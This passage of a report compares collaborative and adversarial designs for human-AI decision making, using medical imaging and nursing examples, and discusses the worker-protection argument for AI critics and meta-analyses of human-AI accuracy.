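# Collaborative and Adversarial Designs for Human-AI Decision Making

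## What counts as a collaborative or an adversarial design

In human-AI decision making, a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision, and the person usually has the final say. Researchers have studied it in medical diagnosis, bail decisions, lending and many invented tasks. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the experiments, describes the usual form, in which the AI gives a prediction or recommendation and the person follows or ignores it. This is a collaborative design, meaning that the AI works on the same question as the person and offers its own answer or does part of the work. In an adversarial design, the AI tests the decision the person has made with counterevidence, alternative explanations or the case for another answer. Researchers disagree about which design serves people better, partly because they use the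 same words for different arrangements.

### One X-ray, six arrangements

Suppose a doctor has to say whether a chest X-ray shows a tumour. With a **recommender**, the software analyses the same image and displays a verdict, perhaps with a confidence figure or a highlighted region. The design is AI-first if the verdict is on the screen when the doctor opens the image, and human-first if the doctor has to record a reading before the verdict appears. In both versions the doctor may reject the verdict.

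Radiologists call AI-first software a "concurrent reader" and human-first software a "second reader", according to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes the steps for lung scans. With a second reader, the radiologist reads the scan unaided, runs the detection software, and then goes over the scan again to judge each mark the software made. Concurrent reading saves time by skipping the unaided reading. With a "first reader", the radiologist looks only at what the software has flagged. This saves the most work, but *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* points out that it also requires the most accurate software, because the radiologist may never see a nodule that the software misses.

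Making the doctor answer first is an example of **cognitive forcing**, an interface feature that makes people think before they can use the AI's answer. Other versions delay the answer or show it only on request. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments, which found that people who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, while people who commit to their own answer first are less likely to go along with a wrong recommendation. Cognitive forcing changes when the recommendation arrives, but the software's role is still to recommend an answer.

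An **analyser** presents evidence but gives no verdict. Before or after a doctor's first reading, it might list the features of the shadow that favour a tumour and those that favour an old scar, and leave the doctor to weigh them. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one for an experiment in which people sorted news items into business, entertainment or politics. It highlighted the words that counted for and against each category. It also marked the two categories that the model rated most likely, so it wasn't entirely neutral.

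A **devil's advocate** argues against the doctor's reading, whatever it is, after the doctor has given it. The software presents the evidence for something harmless if the doctor reports a tumour, and the evidence for a tumour if the doctor reports nothing. Ma and colleagues built a version that named one other category worth exploring and criticised participants even where the model agreed with them.

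A **selective critic** also responds after the doctor, but it makes its own reading in the background and objects only when the two readings conflict. On a yes-or-no question, this makes it more like a recommender than it looks. An objection to "no tumour" means that the model's answer is "tumour", and silence means that the model agrees, so a doctor who is used to the critic can infer the model's answer on every film. The devil's advocate reveals much less, because it objects whether or not the model agrees with the doctor. With seven possible diagnoses instead of two, the selective critic's objection would also reveal less, since it would rule out only the doctor's choice.

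In an **independent design**, the doctor and the software read the film without seeing each other's answers, and a rule fixed in advance settles disagreements. The rule might be a second doctor's vote or a calculation. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025), a review of 105 experimental papers, mentions one in which the person's answer and the AI's were averaged. The independent design is the only arrangement in which the first doctor may lose the final say.

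| Arrangement | Whose judgment comes first | Does the AI state an answer? | When its output appears | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, AI-first | The AI's | Yes | With the X-ray, every time | The doctor |
| Recommender, human-first | The doctor's | Yes | After the doctor's reading, every time | The doctor |
| Analyser | Either | No, only evidence on each option | Before or after the doctor's reading | The doctor |
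| Devil's advocate | The doctor's | No, only a case against the doctor's answer | After every reading | The doctor |
| Selective critic | The doctor's | Not outright, but an objection may reveal it | Only when the readings conflict | The doctor |
| Independent design | Neither sees the other's | Yes | After both readings | A fixed rule |

Most research has studied designs in the top row. Gomez and colleagues divided the 105 papers they reviewed into 131 interaction sequences, of which 67 were AI-first and 28 were human-first. In health care, 14 were AI-first and 4 were human-first. Their taxonomy has seven named patterns, none of which is defined by opposition to the person's answer.

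Clinical trials also seem to lean towards AI-first designs. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026), two human reviewers and six language models classified the registry entries of 15 trials, and the consensus was that 13 were AI-first. The researchers picked the 15 for variety, so this proportion is not an estimate for trials in general. Their more useful finding is that the order is hard to establish, because human-first was one of the two categories on which the classifiers agreed least. A trial's registry entry is often not enough to tell which row of the table the trial tested.

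### The word "adversarial"

In computer security, "adversarial" refers to attacks on a system, and *Position* (2025) uses the word this way when discussing attacks on AI that supports human decisions. This sense is unrelated to the designs above.

People who write about AI that challenges its user use "adversarial" either strictly or loosely. Malone, Afroogh and colleagues (2024) use it strictly in *When Trust is Zero Sum*. Their example is also a doctor and an X-ray. If the algorithm suggests that a tumour is present or absent, they call the arrangement ordinary collaboration, whether the doctor makes a separate recommendation or only checks the algorithm's for errors. An adversarial algorithm's task is instead "to scrutinize the basis for the human's decision". It can look for counterevidence, offer other explanations of the evidence the doctor relied on, or make the best case for the opposite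 position, but it does not make a rival recommendation.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025), which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, uses "adversarial" more loosely. It defines adversarial AI as a source of counterarguments and alternative viewpoints, but its medical example is a second opinion, in which the AI assesses a patient after a specialist has done so. It cites work by Dai and Singh for the finding that this reduces missed diagnoses by roughly 38% to 68% compared with using no AI. An AI that gives a second opinion answers the same question as the specialist, which is ordinary collaboration by the 2024 definition. The same figure would therefore support adversarial designs under the 2025 usage and collaborative designs under the 2024 definition.

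Related terms are also used inconsistently. Herrmann (2026), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, searched the literature for "sparring partner" and found that authors use it for both devil's advocacy and second opinions. Some treat "coach" and "tutor" as synonyms for the term, while others contrast them with it. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, lists "provocateur", "antagonist" and "coach" as metaphors for AI that challenges people. "Collaboration" is vague too. Lai and colleagues found it used, along with "interaction" and "teaming", as a generic name for the whole field.

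This report classifies designs by the AI's task. A design is adversarial if the AI's task is to test a decision the person has already reached, as devil's advocates and selective critics do. An AI that only gives a second opinion is a human-first recommender, so it counts as collaborative even when it sharply disagrees with the person. This definition is close to the strict usage, but it allows an adversarial AI to have its own answer and to reveal it. Without this allowance, the definition would exclude nearly every selective critic. On a yes-or-no question, the best defence of the opposite position is also hard to distinguish from a rival answer.

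The analyser is close to the border between collaborative and adversarial designs. It is collaborative if it sets out the evidence on every option alike, because it then does a share of the work. If it instead waits for the doctor's hypothesis and then presents the evidence against it, it starts to act as a critic. The independent design is neither collaborative nor adversarial, since neither party responds to the other.

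### Where the designs come from

The practice of appointing someone to disagree predates this software. In management research, Charles Schwenk, David Schweiger and others compared devil's advocacy in groups with plain consensus and with dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Such techniques can lead to more creative and better decisions, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), but the person appointed to disagree faces strained relations with colleagues. People also struggle to argue for what they do not believe, and their counterarguments are weak. Part of the appeal of using software is that it has no relationships with colleagues to strain. However, people may not take an objection seriously once they know that the software always objects.

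The closest technical predecessors are the expert critiquing systems of the 1980s and 1990s. An ordinary expert system of that time took in a problem and produced a solution, whereas a critiquing system also took in the user's proposed solution and commented on it. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, credits the physician and computer scientist Perry Miller with bringing the idea to a wider audience through a 1986 book. Miller's ATTENDING system reviewed plans for anaesthesia. According to Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, it broke the doctor's plan into goals and subgoals, then used its own solution generator to check each one from the top down.

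ATTENDING was thus a differential critic, which works out its own answer and comments on how the user's differs. An analytical critic checks the user's proposal against rules without generating an answer. One example is JANUS, a kitchen design program that looked for undesirable arrangements of sink, stove and cupboards but could not design a kitchen. Irandoust argues that where several good solutions exist, a differential critic may object to the user's plan merely because it differs from the critic's own, and cannot explain what is wrong with the user's plan. Critic software therefore reflected the split between strict and loose senses of "adversarial" decades before anyone argued over the word.

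The selective critic dates from the same period. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) describes a critic with a "difference analyser", which compares the user's solution with the machine's and checks whether any difference is important enough to interrupt the user. An earlier hospital system, HELP, monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert when it detected a reason against one. Another critic of this family, AIDA, checked how laboratory staff identified antibodies in blood, and researchers later tested it with practising technologists.

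These systems had a practical advantage besides tact. Hagglund notes that a critic can be useful with only partial knowledge of its field, whereas an expert system has to be reasonably complete before anyone can rely on it. But a critic for a given task is typically harder to build, because it has to handle whatever approach the user takes.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted "adversarial collaboration" as a way for scientists with opposing hypotheses to jointly design an experiment that both sides accept as a fair test, instead of running competing ones. Malone and colleagues borrow the term for human-AI decision making, but the two parties in their version are not equals, as Kahneman's scientists are. The person makes the first recommendation, the AI only questions it, and the person makes the final one. Malone and colleagues want this asymmetry because they see adversarial design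 as a way to protect workers.

The best-known account of the analyser is *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who is not the Miller who wrote ATTENDING. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it. The paper calls software like Prudence "evaluative AI" and gives the example of a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The program narrows these to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, the program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. By this standard, cognitive forcing does not go far enough,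 because it only delays the program's recommendation.

Part of the argument rests on Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about all of them did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This seems to favour a critic at least as much as an even-handed analyser. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence as well. Participants in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) engaged with the evidence only superficially.

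### Three measures

**Accuracy** is the share of decisions that turn out right. To see where an AI helps and where it hurts, researchers split the errors by whether the AI was right. **Over-reliance** is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and **under-reliance** is rejecting it when it is right. Ma and colleagues compute them like this:

Over-reliance = wrong final decisions where the AI was wrong ÷ all cases where the AI was wrong

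Under-reliance = wrong final decisions where the AI was right ÷ all cases where the AI was right

Suppose that a doctor reads ten X-rays with a human-first recommender. The cases are invented.

| Case | AI | Doctor's first reading | Doctor's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right | Right |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
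| 9 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The AI is wrong in three cases, and the doctor's final decision is wrong in two of those (8 and 10), so over-reliance is 2/3, or 67%. The AI is right in seven cases, and the doctor ends up wrong in one of them (7), so under-reliance is 1/7, or 14%. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *O* over-reliance and *U* under-reliance, then:

Final accuracy = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*)

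The pair's accuracy here is 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7. The AI was also right seven times out of ten, as was the doctor before seeing its answers, so pairing them did not improve accuracy.

**Complementarity** means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which here would take eight correct decisions. They would have reached eight if the doctor had kept to the original decision on case 8. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes complementarity from augmentation, in which the pair only has to do better than the person alone. If the doctor alone scored seven, the AI nine and the pair eight, that would be augmentation without complementarity, and the hospital would get more correct decisions by letting the AI decide.

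Case 10 counts as over-reliance even though the doctor was wrong from the start and the AI changed nothing. A recommender would confirm the mistake, and a selective critic would stay silent. A devil's advocate would challenge it, but would also challenge the correct readings in cases 1 to 5, and might lead the doctor to abandon one of them. The formulas also measure something different for an analyser or a devil's advocate. These designs give no answer to accept or reject, so Ma and colleagues score people against a prediction that the model made but the interface did not show. For these designs, "over-reliance" means being wrong when the hidden prediction was wrong.

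**Epistemic autonomy**, the second measure, is a person's capacity to form judgments through their own reasoning and in line with their own values. It applies to both the decision maker, who works with the AI, and the end user, whom the decision serves. Here the decision maker is the doctor, who keeps this autonomy by still examining the film and reasoning their way to a reading. The end user is the patient, who needs enough information to choose a treatment that fits their own priorities. Malone and colleagues expect that doctors will sometimes be obliged to tell patients about the counterevidence the AI raised. Experiments mostly measure something narrower. For example, Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how far the AI helped them keep the freedom to decide as they saw fit, but a person could feel free to decide and still copy every answer from the AI.

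**Harm to workers** covers only harm to the decision maker. Harm to a patient, such as a missed tumour, counts as a failure of accuracy. One harm to workers is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after working with an AI that helps with it. Another is epistemic harm, a term that Malone and colleagues take from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Competent people suffer it when others do not give their knowledge and judgment the trust they merit. Unlike a loss of autonomy, it depends on how employers and patients treat the doctor, whose reasoning may be as good as ever. It can also grow while accuracy improves. For example, a hospital that let its nurses act only when the software agreed with them might make fewer mistakes, but it would give the nurses' judgment less weight.

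## The case for adversarial design as a protection for workers

Most writing about automation and work concerns people who lose their jobs. Malone and colleagues are interested in the people who keep theirs. One common remedy for job losses is to design AI that works alongside employees, so that employers still need them. Malone and colleagues think this can leave workers with a job but little say in how they do it, and they propose adversarial design instead. Their argument is philosophical and rests on scenarios, not on an experiment. It has five steps:

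1. Other people's trust in one's expertise is a good. Competent people lose dignity as well as influence when others persistently withhold it.
2. When two recommendations exclude each other, following one means rejecting the other, so trust in the AI comes at the worker's expense.
3. Workers who must defer to an AI, or reach agreement with it before acting, suffer an epistemic harm even if they keep their jobs.
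4. An AI that does the same task as the worker makes this harm likely and makes the worker easier to replace.
5. An AI that only scrutinises the worker's reasons does not compete for trust, so it avoids both problems.

Few people would deny that trust is worth having. The rest of the argument is easier to dispute.

### Is trust a rivalrous good?

A good is rivalrous if one party's having it leaves less for others. Jobs are an obvious example, and Malone and colleagues think trust is another. They define trust as a disposition to see others as competent and truthful, which promotes reliance on them. If a doctor prescribes one treatment and a program recommends an incompatible one, the patient can follow only one of them.

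Here they draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who used the phrase "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which people need principles of justice. Taylor (2014), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, describes these as the circumstances that make human cooperation both necessary and possible. The relevant one here is scarcity, since nobody needs rules for sharing something that never runs short. If people and AI systems compete for trust, it can be distributed fairly or unfairly. Malone and colleagues want to design the AI so that this competition never starts, and they do not propose a fair way to divide trust.

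In Malone and colleagues' main example, two patients choose among a male doctor, a female doctor and an AI, all good enough to trust. One of the three will end up with no patient, and since all are competent, patients' prejudice can determine which one. Malone and colleagues cite studies in which patients rated female doctors less favourably than male ones. If patients ranked the AI below male doctors but above female doctors, it would take over the work of the female doctors while the male doctors kept theirs.

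Fricker, the philosopher who supplied much of their vocabulary, rejects the general premise, arguing in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) that credibility is not usually finite. On this view, a hearer should give each speaker as much credibility as the evidence of their truthfulness supports, and can do this for any number of speakers. Fricker allows exceptions, and calls the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* a "zero-sum contest" between the word of a Black man and that of a white girl. In *Perfectioning trust, reinforcing testimony*, Gil (2008) asks whether people sometimes compete for credibility, so that it can be shared fairly or unfairly. In *Replies to critics* (2008), Fricker concedes that one person's excess can be another's deficit, but still locates the injustice in the prejudice behind the deficit.

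The scarcity premise is much safer when it is about adoption rather than credibility. In an invented example, a nurse and an AI assess the same 100 patients. The nurse is right about 90 and the AI about 95, and they are never wrong about the same patient. They therefore disagree about 15 patients, and the AI is right about 10 of those. The hospital can give both the credibility they have earned, because the AI's accuracy doesn't lower the nurse's. But it can act on only one assessment for each of the 15 disputed patients, so adoption is scarce. Malone and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that "adoptions are rivalrous".

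It is also narrower, since people can often combine advice. Malone and colleagues accept that a person can trust several advisers on the same decision, merge conflicting advice into one plan, or hedge. If a doctor and an AI disagree about a shadow on an X-ray, the doctor can order another scan. If they disagree about a dose, the doctor may be able to start low and adjust. The rivalry is real when the options exclude each other and there is no time to learn more, as when a surgeon has to decide whether to operate tonight. Malone and colleagues' case for adversarial design also assumes that total trust can grow, because they expect a better-tested recommendation to make both the worker and the AI more trustworthy. A recommender that improved the doctor's accuracy could also make both more trustworthy.

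The best defence of the premise is in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (Lackey, 2018). Lackey imagines male scientists who rate their female colleagues exactly as reliable as the evidence suggests, but rate themselves even higher without evidence, and so never accept what the women report. The women are disbelieved even though they receive the credibility they are due. Something similar could happen with an AI. Suppose the hospital correctly rates the nurse at 90% but believes, from a sales presentation, that the AI is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 80%. The hospital will side with the AI in every dispute, and the nurse will lose out without having been underrated. The two become rivals for credibility simply because the hospital compares them. *Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* (2025), which models testimony with Bayesian probability, finds that the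 two sides of this debate use different concepts of credibility and that the answer depends on which concept is used. It concludes that, with some qualifications, principles of fair distribution do apply.

A hospital can use its software to overrule the nurse even if it merely relies on the software, as it relies on a thermometer. It therefore makes little difference to the nurse whether an AI is the kind of thing that can be trusted, and so can compete for trust. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that an AI cannot be trusted in this sense, because trust holds only between agents who can answer for their actions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, hold that AI can be a source of both authority and trust.

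### When deferring to an AI wrongs the worker

Malone and colleagues describe how workers can keep their jobs but lose responsibility within them. An employer adds an AI, sees that it performs well, and requires staff to consult it or agree with it before they act. If a worker's decision takes effect only when the AI agrees, the worker has become a subordinate, even if the employer calls this double-checking. The worker can then no longer take responsibility for the results in the way that gives work much of its meaning.

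In Malone and colleagues' example, doctors may recommend diagnoses and treatments at their own discretion, while nurses have to defer to a consensus between themselves and an AI. The researchers count this as a harm even though no nurse loses a job or any pay, and they worry that it falls on a mostly female occupation. They add that surgeons whose judgment counts for less at work still have their profession's social status to make up for it, while nurses don't.

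In their terms, an epistemic harm becomes an epistemic injustice when prejudice about the person's identity causes it. Fricker defines testimonial injustice as occurring only when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her central example is Tom Robinson, the defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom the jury disbelieves because he is Black, despite evidence that he could not have committed the crime. She contrasts this with a philosopher who mistakes a fellow ethicist for a medic and so discounts his opinion on ethics. That error is innocent, even if it resulted from a careless web search, so it is not a testimonial injustice.

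By Fricker's standard, a hospital that underrates its nurses through an honest mistake does them no testimonial injustice. If it rates them correctly and the AI is better, it hasn't made a mistake at all. Many agreement rules are also ordinary safety measures. For example, hospitals often have two nurses check a dangerous drug before one of them gives it, and neither has much reason to feel insulted.

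One good reply is that Fricker's account covers more than sexism and racism. In *Replies to critics* she treats prejudice as any emotionally motivated resistance to evidence, such as that of scientists who dismiss a new method because they feel threatened by it. A manager who had staked a career on an AI system, and therefore ignored the cases in which the nurses were right, would seem to be prejudiced in this sense. Another good reply drops the requirement of prejudice. *Multi-professional healthcare teams, medical dominance, and institutional epistemic injustice* argues that an institution's structure can produce epistemic injustice even where nobody is prejudiced. On this view, a rule that binds nurses and exempts doctors could wrong the nurses even if everyone who applies it respects them. The exemption is also the main difference between this rule and the two-nurse drug check. If doctors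 also had to reach a consensus with the AI, the nurses would have less reason to complain.

The relative accuracy of the nurses and the AI can also change over time. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* describes cases in which giving a person too little credibility ends up making the low rating true. Nurses who never decide alone get less practice at deciding, so a rule that started from unfounded distrust may later look justified. *Beyond the Algorithm*, which discusses clinical AI in Africa, warns that practitioners may also come to doubt their own recommendations, even when these are better than the AI's. An audit showing that the AI now outperforms the nurses would therefore not show that the hospital had treated them fairly.

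Malone and colleagues show that a worker could keep a job and still suffer this harm, but they don't show that it is common. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) similarly argues that AI tools can fail to recognise their users as qualified experts, and points to clinicians who report "losing control to AI". But *Privilege Under Review* (2026) argues that claims of epistemic injustice in health AI need demonstrable support, and that even a genuine case may not be a reason to reject a system. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* similarly criticises the literature on patients for making sweeping claims with little data. A review of nursing, *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Nursing Professional Experience*, is more cautious. It presents the loss of nurses' authority to templates and algorithms as a possible mechanism, and says that no single study in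 the review found it directly.

### Could a competent critic also decide?

In Malone and colleagues' design, the doctor gives the first opinion and makes the final decision, with perhaps several rounds of criticism in between. The patient hears one joint recommendation and never has to choose between the doctor and the AI, which is supposed to remove the rivalry between them.

A human-first recommender also lets the doctor judge the case first and make the final decision, so the order of events cannot be what protects the doctor. Malone and colleagues could answer that making the final decision may mean little if everyone expects the doctor to follow the recommendation. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) makes a related point, that meaningful control over medical AI suffers when clinicians and patients can contribute too little to the discussion.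 The critic's advantage would then be that it has no answer of its own for the doctor to follow. Whether this is true depends on what the critic can do.

Some critics, such as the kitchen design program JANUS, cannot make decisions themselves. Medical software might detect that a dose is too high for a patient's kidneys but have no information about which of two safe drugs the patient would prefer. Malone and colleagues mention that a doctor or nurse may know what the patient values and whether the patient will be able to keep to a treatment plan. A critic without that information can find flaws in the plan but would be a poor replacement for the person who made it.

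Reading an X-ray is different, because most of the relevant information is in the image. Suppose there are seven possible diagnoses and an AI critic that argues more strongly against wrong diagnoses than against right ones. The hospital could have it argue against all seven and then pick the diagnosis with the weakest case against it, without a doctor. A critic that argues equally well against every diagnosis couldn't replace the doctor in this way, but the strength of its objections also wouldn't help the doctor tell which diagnoses are wrong. It might still help by pointing out a detail the doctor had missed, leaving the doctor to judge how much it matters. Apart from that, a critic's objections help the doctor only if they are stronger against wrong diagnoses, which is also what would let the hospital decide without the doctor.

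A general-purpose language model doesn't need this procedure, because it will criticise a diagnosis in response to one request and offer its own in response to the next. It is adversarial only when instructed to be, and whoever controls the instructions can quickly change them. Malone and colleagues complain that in ordinary collaboration the workplace may give the doctor the final say, but "the design of the algorithm itself does not". The design of a general model told to act as a critic doesn't give the doctor the final say either.

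The best reply is that being able to do a job doesn't entitle anyone to do it. An appeal court could often decide a case afresh, but much of its work is reviewing the lower court's reasons. A thesis supervisor might well write a better thesis than the student, but the student still writes it. Workplaces can likewise limit an AI to reviewing workers' decisions, and a screen that shows objections but no verdict makes that limit easier to keep. This reply seems right, but it means that the protection comes mostly from the rule about how to use the software. The examples are also awkward for the argument, because the appeal court and the supervisor both outrank the people they review.

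### Criticism as distrust and as surveillance

Malone and colleagues see scrutiny as a form of respect. They argue that recognising people as experts doesn't require blind trust, and that an AI that engages with a worker's reasons treats them as worth considering. Researchers who review each other's papers would probably agree in principle, but a nurse may not feel respected by an AI that objects after every decision.

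The effect on workers depends heavily on the type of critic. A devil's advocate objects to everybody, so its objections imply nothing about a nurse's competence, but the nurse has to deal with objections to good decisions. A selective critic takes up less time, but each objection implies that this nurse is probably wrong about this patient. *Processual epistemic burdens and the struggles for recognition* (2026) studies gig workers on digital platforms, who have to become "perpetual investigators, translators, and litigants" to defend their claims. The parallel is loose, because these workers are up against companies and opaque algorithms, not software that criticises their reasoning. Still, having to justify oneself repeatedly is a burden even for someone who wins every time. It also matters who the burden falls on. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists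 "epistemic exploitation", in which marginalised people carry too much of the work of explaining and informing, among the forms of epistemic injustice. A hospital that made its nurses answer the critic but excused its surgeons would be open to that charge.

Adversarial design also creates a record of the worker's own judgment, because the worker has to commit to a decision before a critic can object to it. An AI-first recommender never captures what the nurse would have concluded alone. In the example of the 100 patients, a selective critic's log would contain 15 objections and, once the outcomes were known, a dated list of the nurse's 10 mistakes. A manager could use the log for training or to decide whom to dismiss. A human-first recommender has the same drawback.

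In *Virtue and Structure in Epistemic Justice at Work*, Forsell (2025) discusses a system that monitors telemarketers' performance and argues that open-minded individuals are not enough to secure epistemic justice at work. Employers also have to change whose interpretation counts, make the system more transparent and support dissent. For a hospital's critic, this might mean letting nurses add their own account to the record and override the critic's objections without penalty. The hospital could also keep individual logs from managers and have staff of every rank use the critic. But managers who cannot see these logs may take longer to notice a nurse who is making dangerous mistakes. Pooled logs would at least reveal a faulty critic.

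A separate problem arises if the doctor has to disclose the AI's counterevidence to patients. A patient who hears the conclusion followed by the best case against it may feel obliged to choose between the doctor and the AI, which the joint recommendation was supposed to prevent. But the patient would also hear how the doctor answered the objection, and if the doctor has a good answer, it might increase the patient's trust in the doctor.

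### What stops an employer from removing the worker later?

Malone and colleagues claim that adversarial design avoids the possibility of total automation because the AI's contribution is "necessarily subordinate" to the worker's. "Necessarily" is too strong, since they themselves describe employers who replace people because an AI performs better or costs less, and making the AI a critic changes neither incentive. It may even help such an employer, who could see from the log of the 15 disputes that the AI was right in 10. The nurse's written answers to the objections would also be good training data for a replacement. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* uses "epistemic appropriation" for cases in which dominant parties take knowledge from marginalised communities while the credit and benefits go elsewhere. Training the replacement on the nurse's answers would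 come close to that.

The worker's best protection is to be right often enough when the two disagree. The nurse and the AI are both right about 85 of the 100 patients, so the result depends on the other 15:

| What the nurse does in the 15 disputes | Disputes settled correctly | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes the original decision | 5 | 90 |
| Changes some decisions, often wrongly | 8 | 93 |
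| Always gives way to the AI | 10 | 95 |
| Usually recognises which side is right | 13 | 98 |

A nurse who settles 13 disputes correctly brings the total to 98 correct decisions per hundred, three more than the AI would make alone. This result, called complementarity, gives even an employer who cares only about accuracy a reason to keep the nurse. But a nurse who achieved complementarity with a recommender would be just as safe from replacement. The argument for adversarial design would be stronger if critics helped people settle disputes better than recommenders do, but philosophy can't establish that they do. If the nurse settles only 8 disputes correctly, keeping the nurse in charge results in two fewer correct decisions per hundred than letting the AI decide alone. Malone and colleagues accept that accuracy sometimes matters more than harm to the worker.

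If the pair does no better than the AI alone, the worker needs protection from outside the software, such as a contract or a law that requires a person to decide. Bargaining may not be enough to secure it. A post on the UK Labour Law Blog (2026) argues that workers enter employment already at an epistemic disadvantage, which makes it harder for them to recognise exploitation and to be believed when they describe it. Malone and colleagues present adversarial design as something to use "instead of or in addition to" changes in the organisation, but using it in addition to them is easier to defend. A hospital could agree with its nurses that the critic will never display a verdict, that nobody will train a replacement on their answers, and that any change requires their consent. Without such an agreement, the hospital could turn the critic into a recommender at any time.

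## What models and pooled data say about accuracy

Experiments can measure how well people settle disputes with an AI, which philosophical argument could not establish. The best-known summary of such experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. (This is Thomas Malone of MIT, not the Malone who argued for adversarial design.) Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

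| Person and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

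On average, therefore, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The pair outperformed both when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. One set of experiments in the pool used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, less than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the meta-analysis did not measure that skill.

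In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The result therefore applies mostly to recommenders and provides very little evidence about critics. It also provides little evidence about dividing up the work, because only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

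### Later updates and a dispute

Newer data don't suggest that the loss is fading as AI improves, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier pool. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

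In the new data, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the 2024 recommendation to give the AI only the parts it clearly does better. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the pattern as an idea to test.

A more basic objection is that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31).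 When they received both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but it was based on 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is only correlational.

The objection seems plausible to me as far as it goes, but it would help some workplaces more than others.

 A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and may never hear about the patients who were sent home.

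### Keeping the two judgments apart

If people are poor at weighing an AI's advice, one remedy is to have them decide without seeing it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an independent design that they call the hybrid confirmation tree. If the first person and the AI disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers used 10 existing datasets, rather than live participants, to calculate what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of people. The datasets contained 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The cases were skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The researchers compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice on the same cases.

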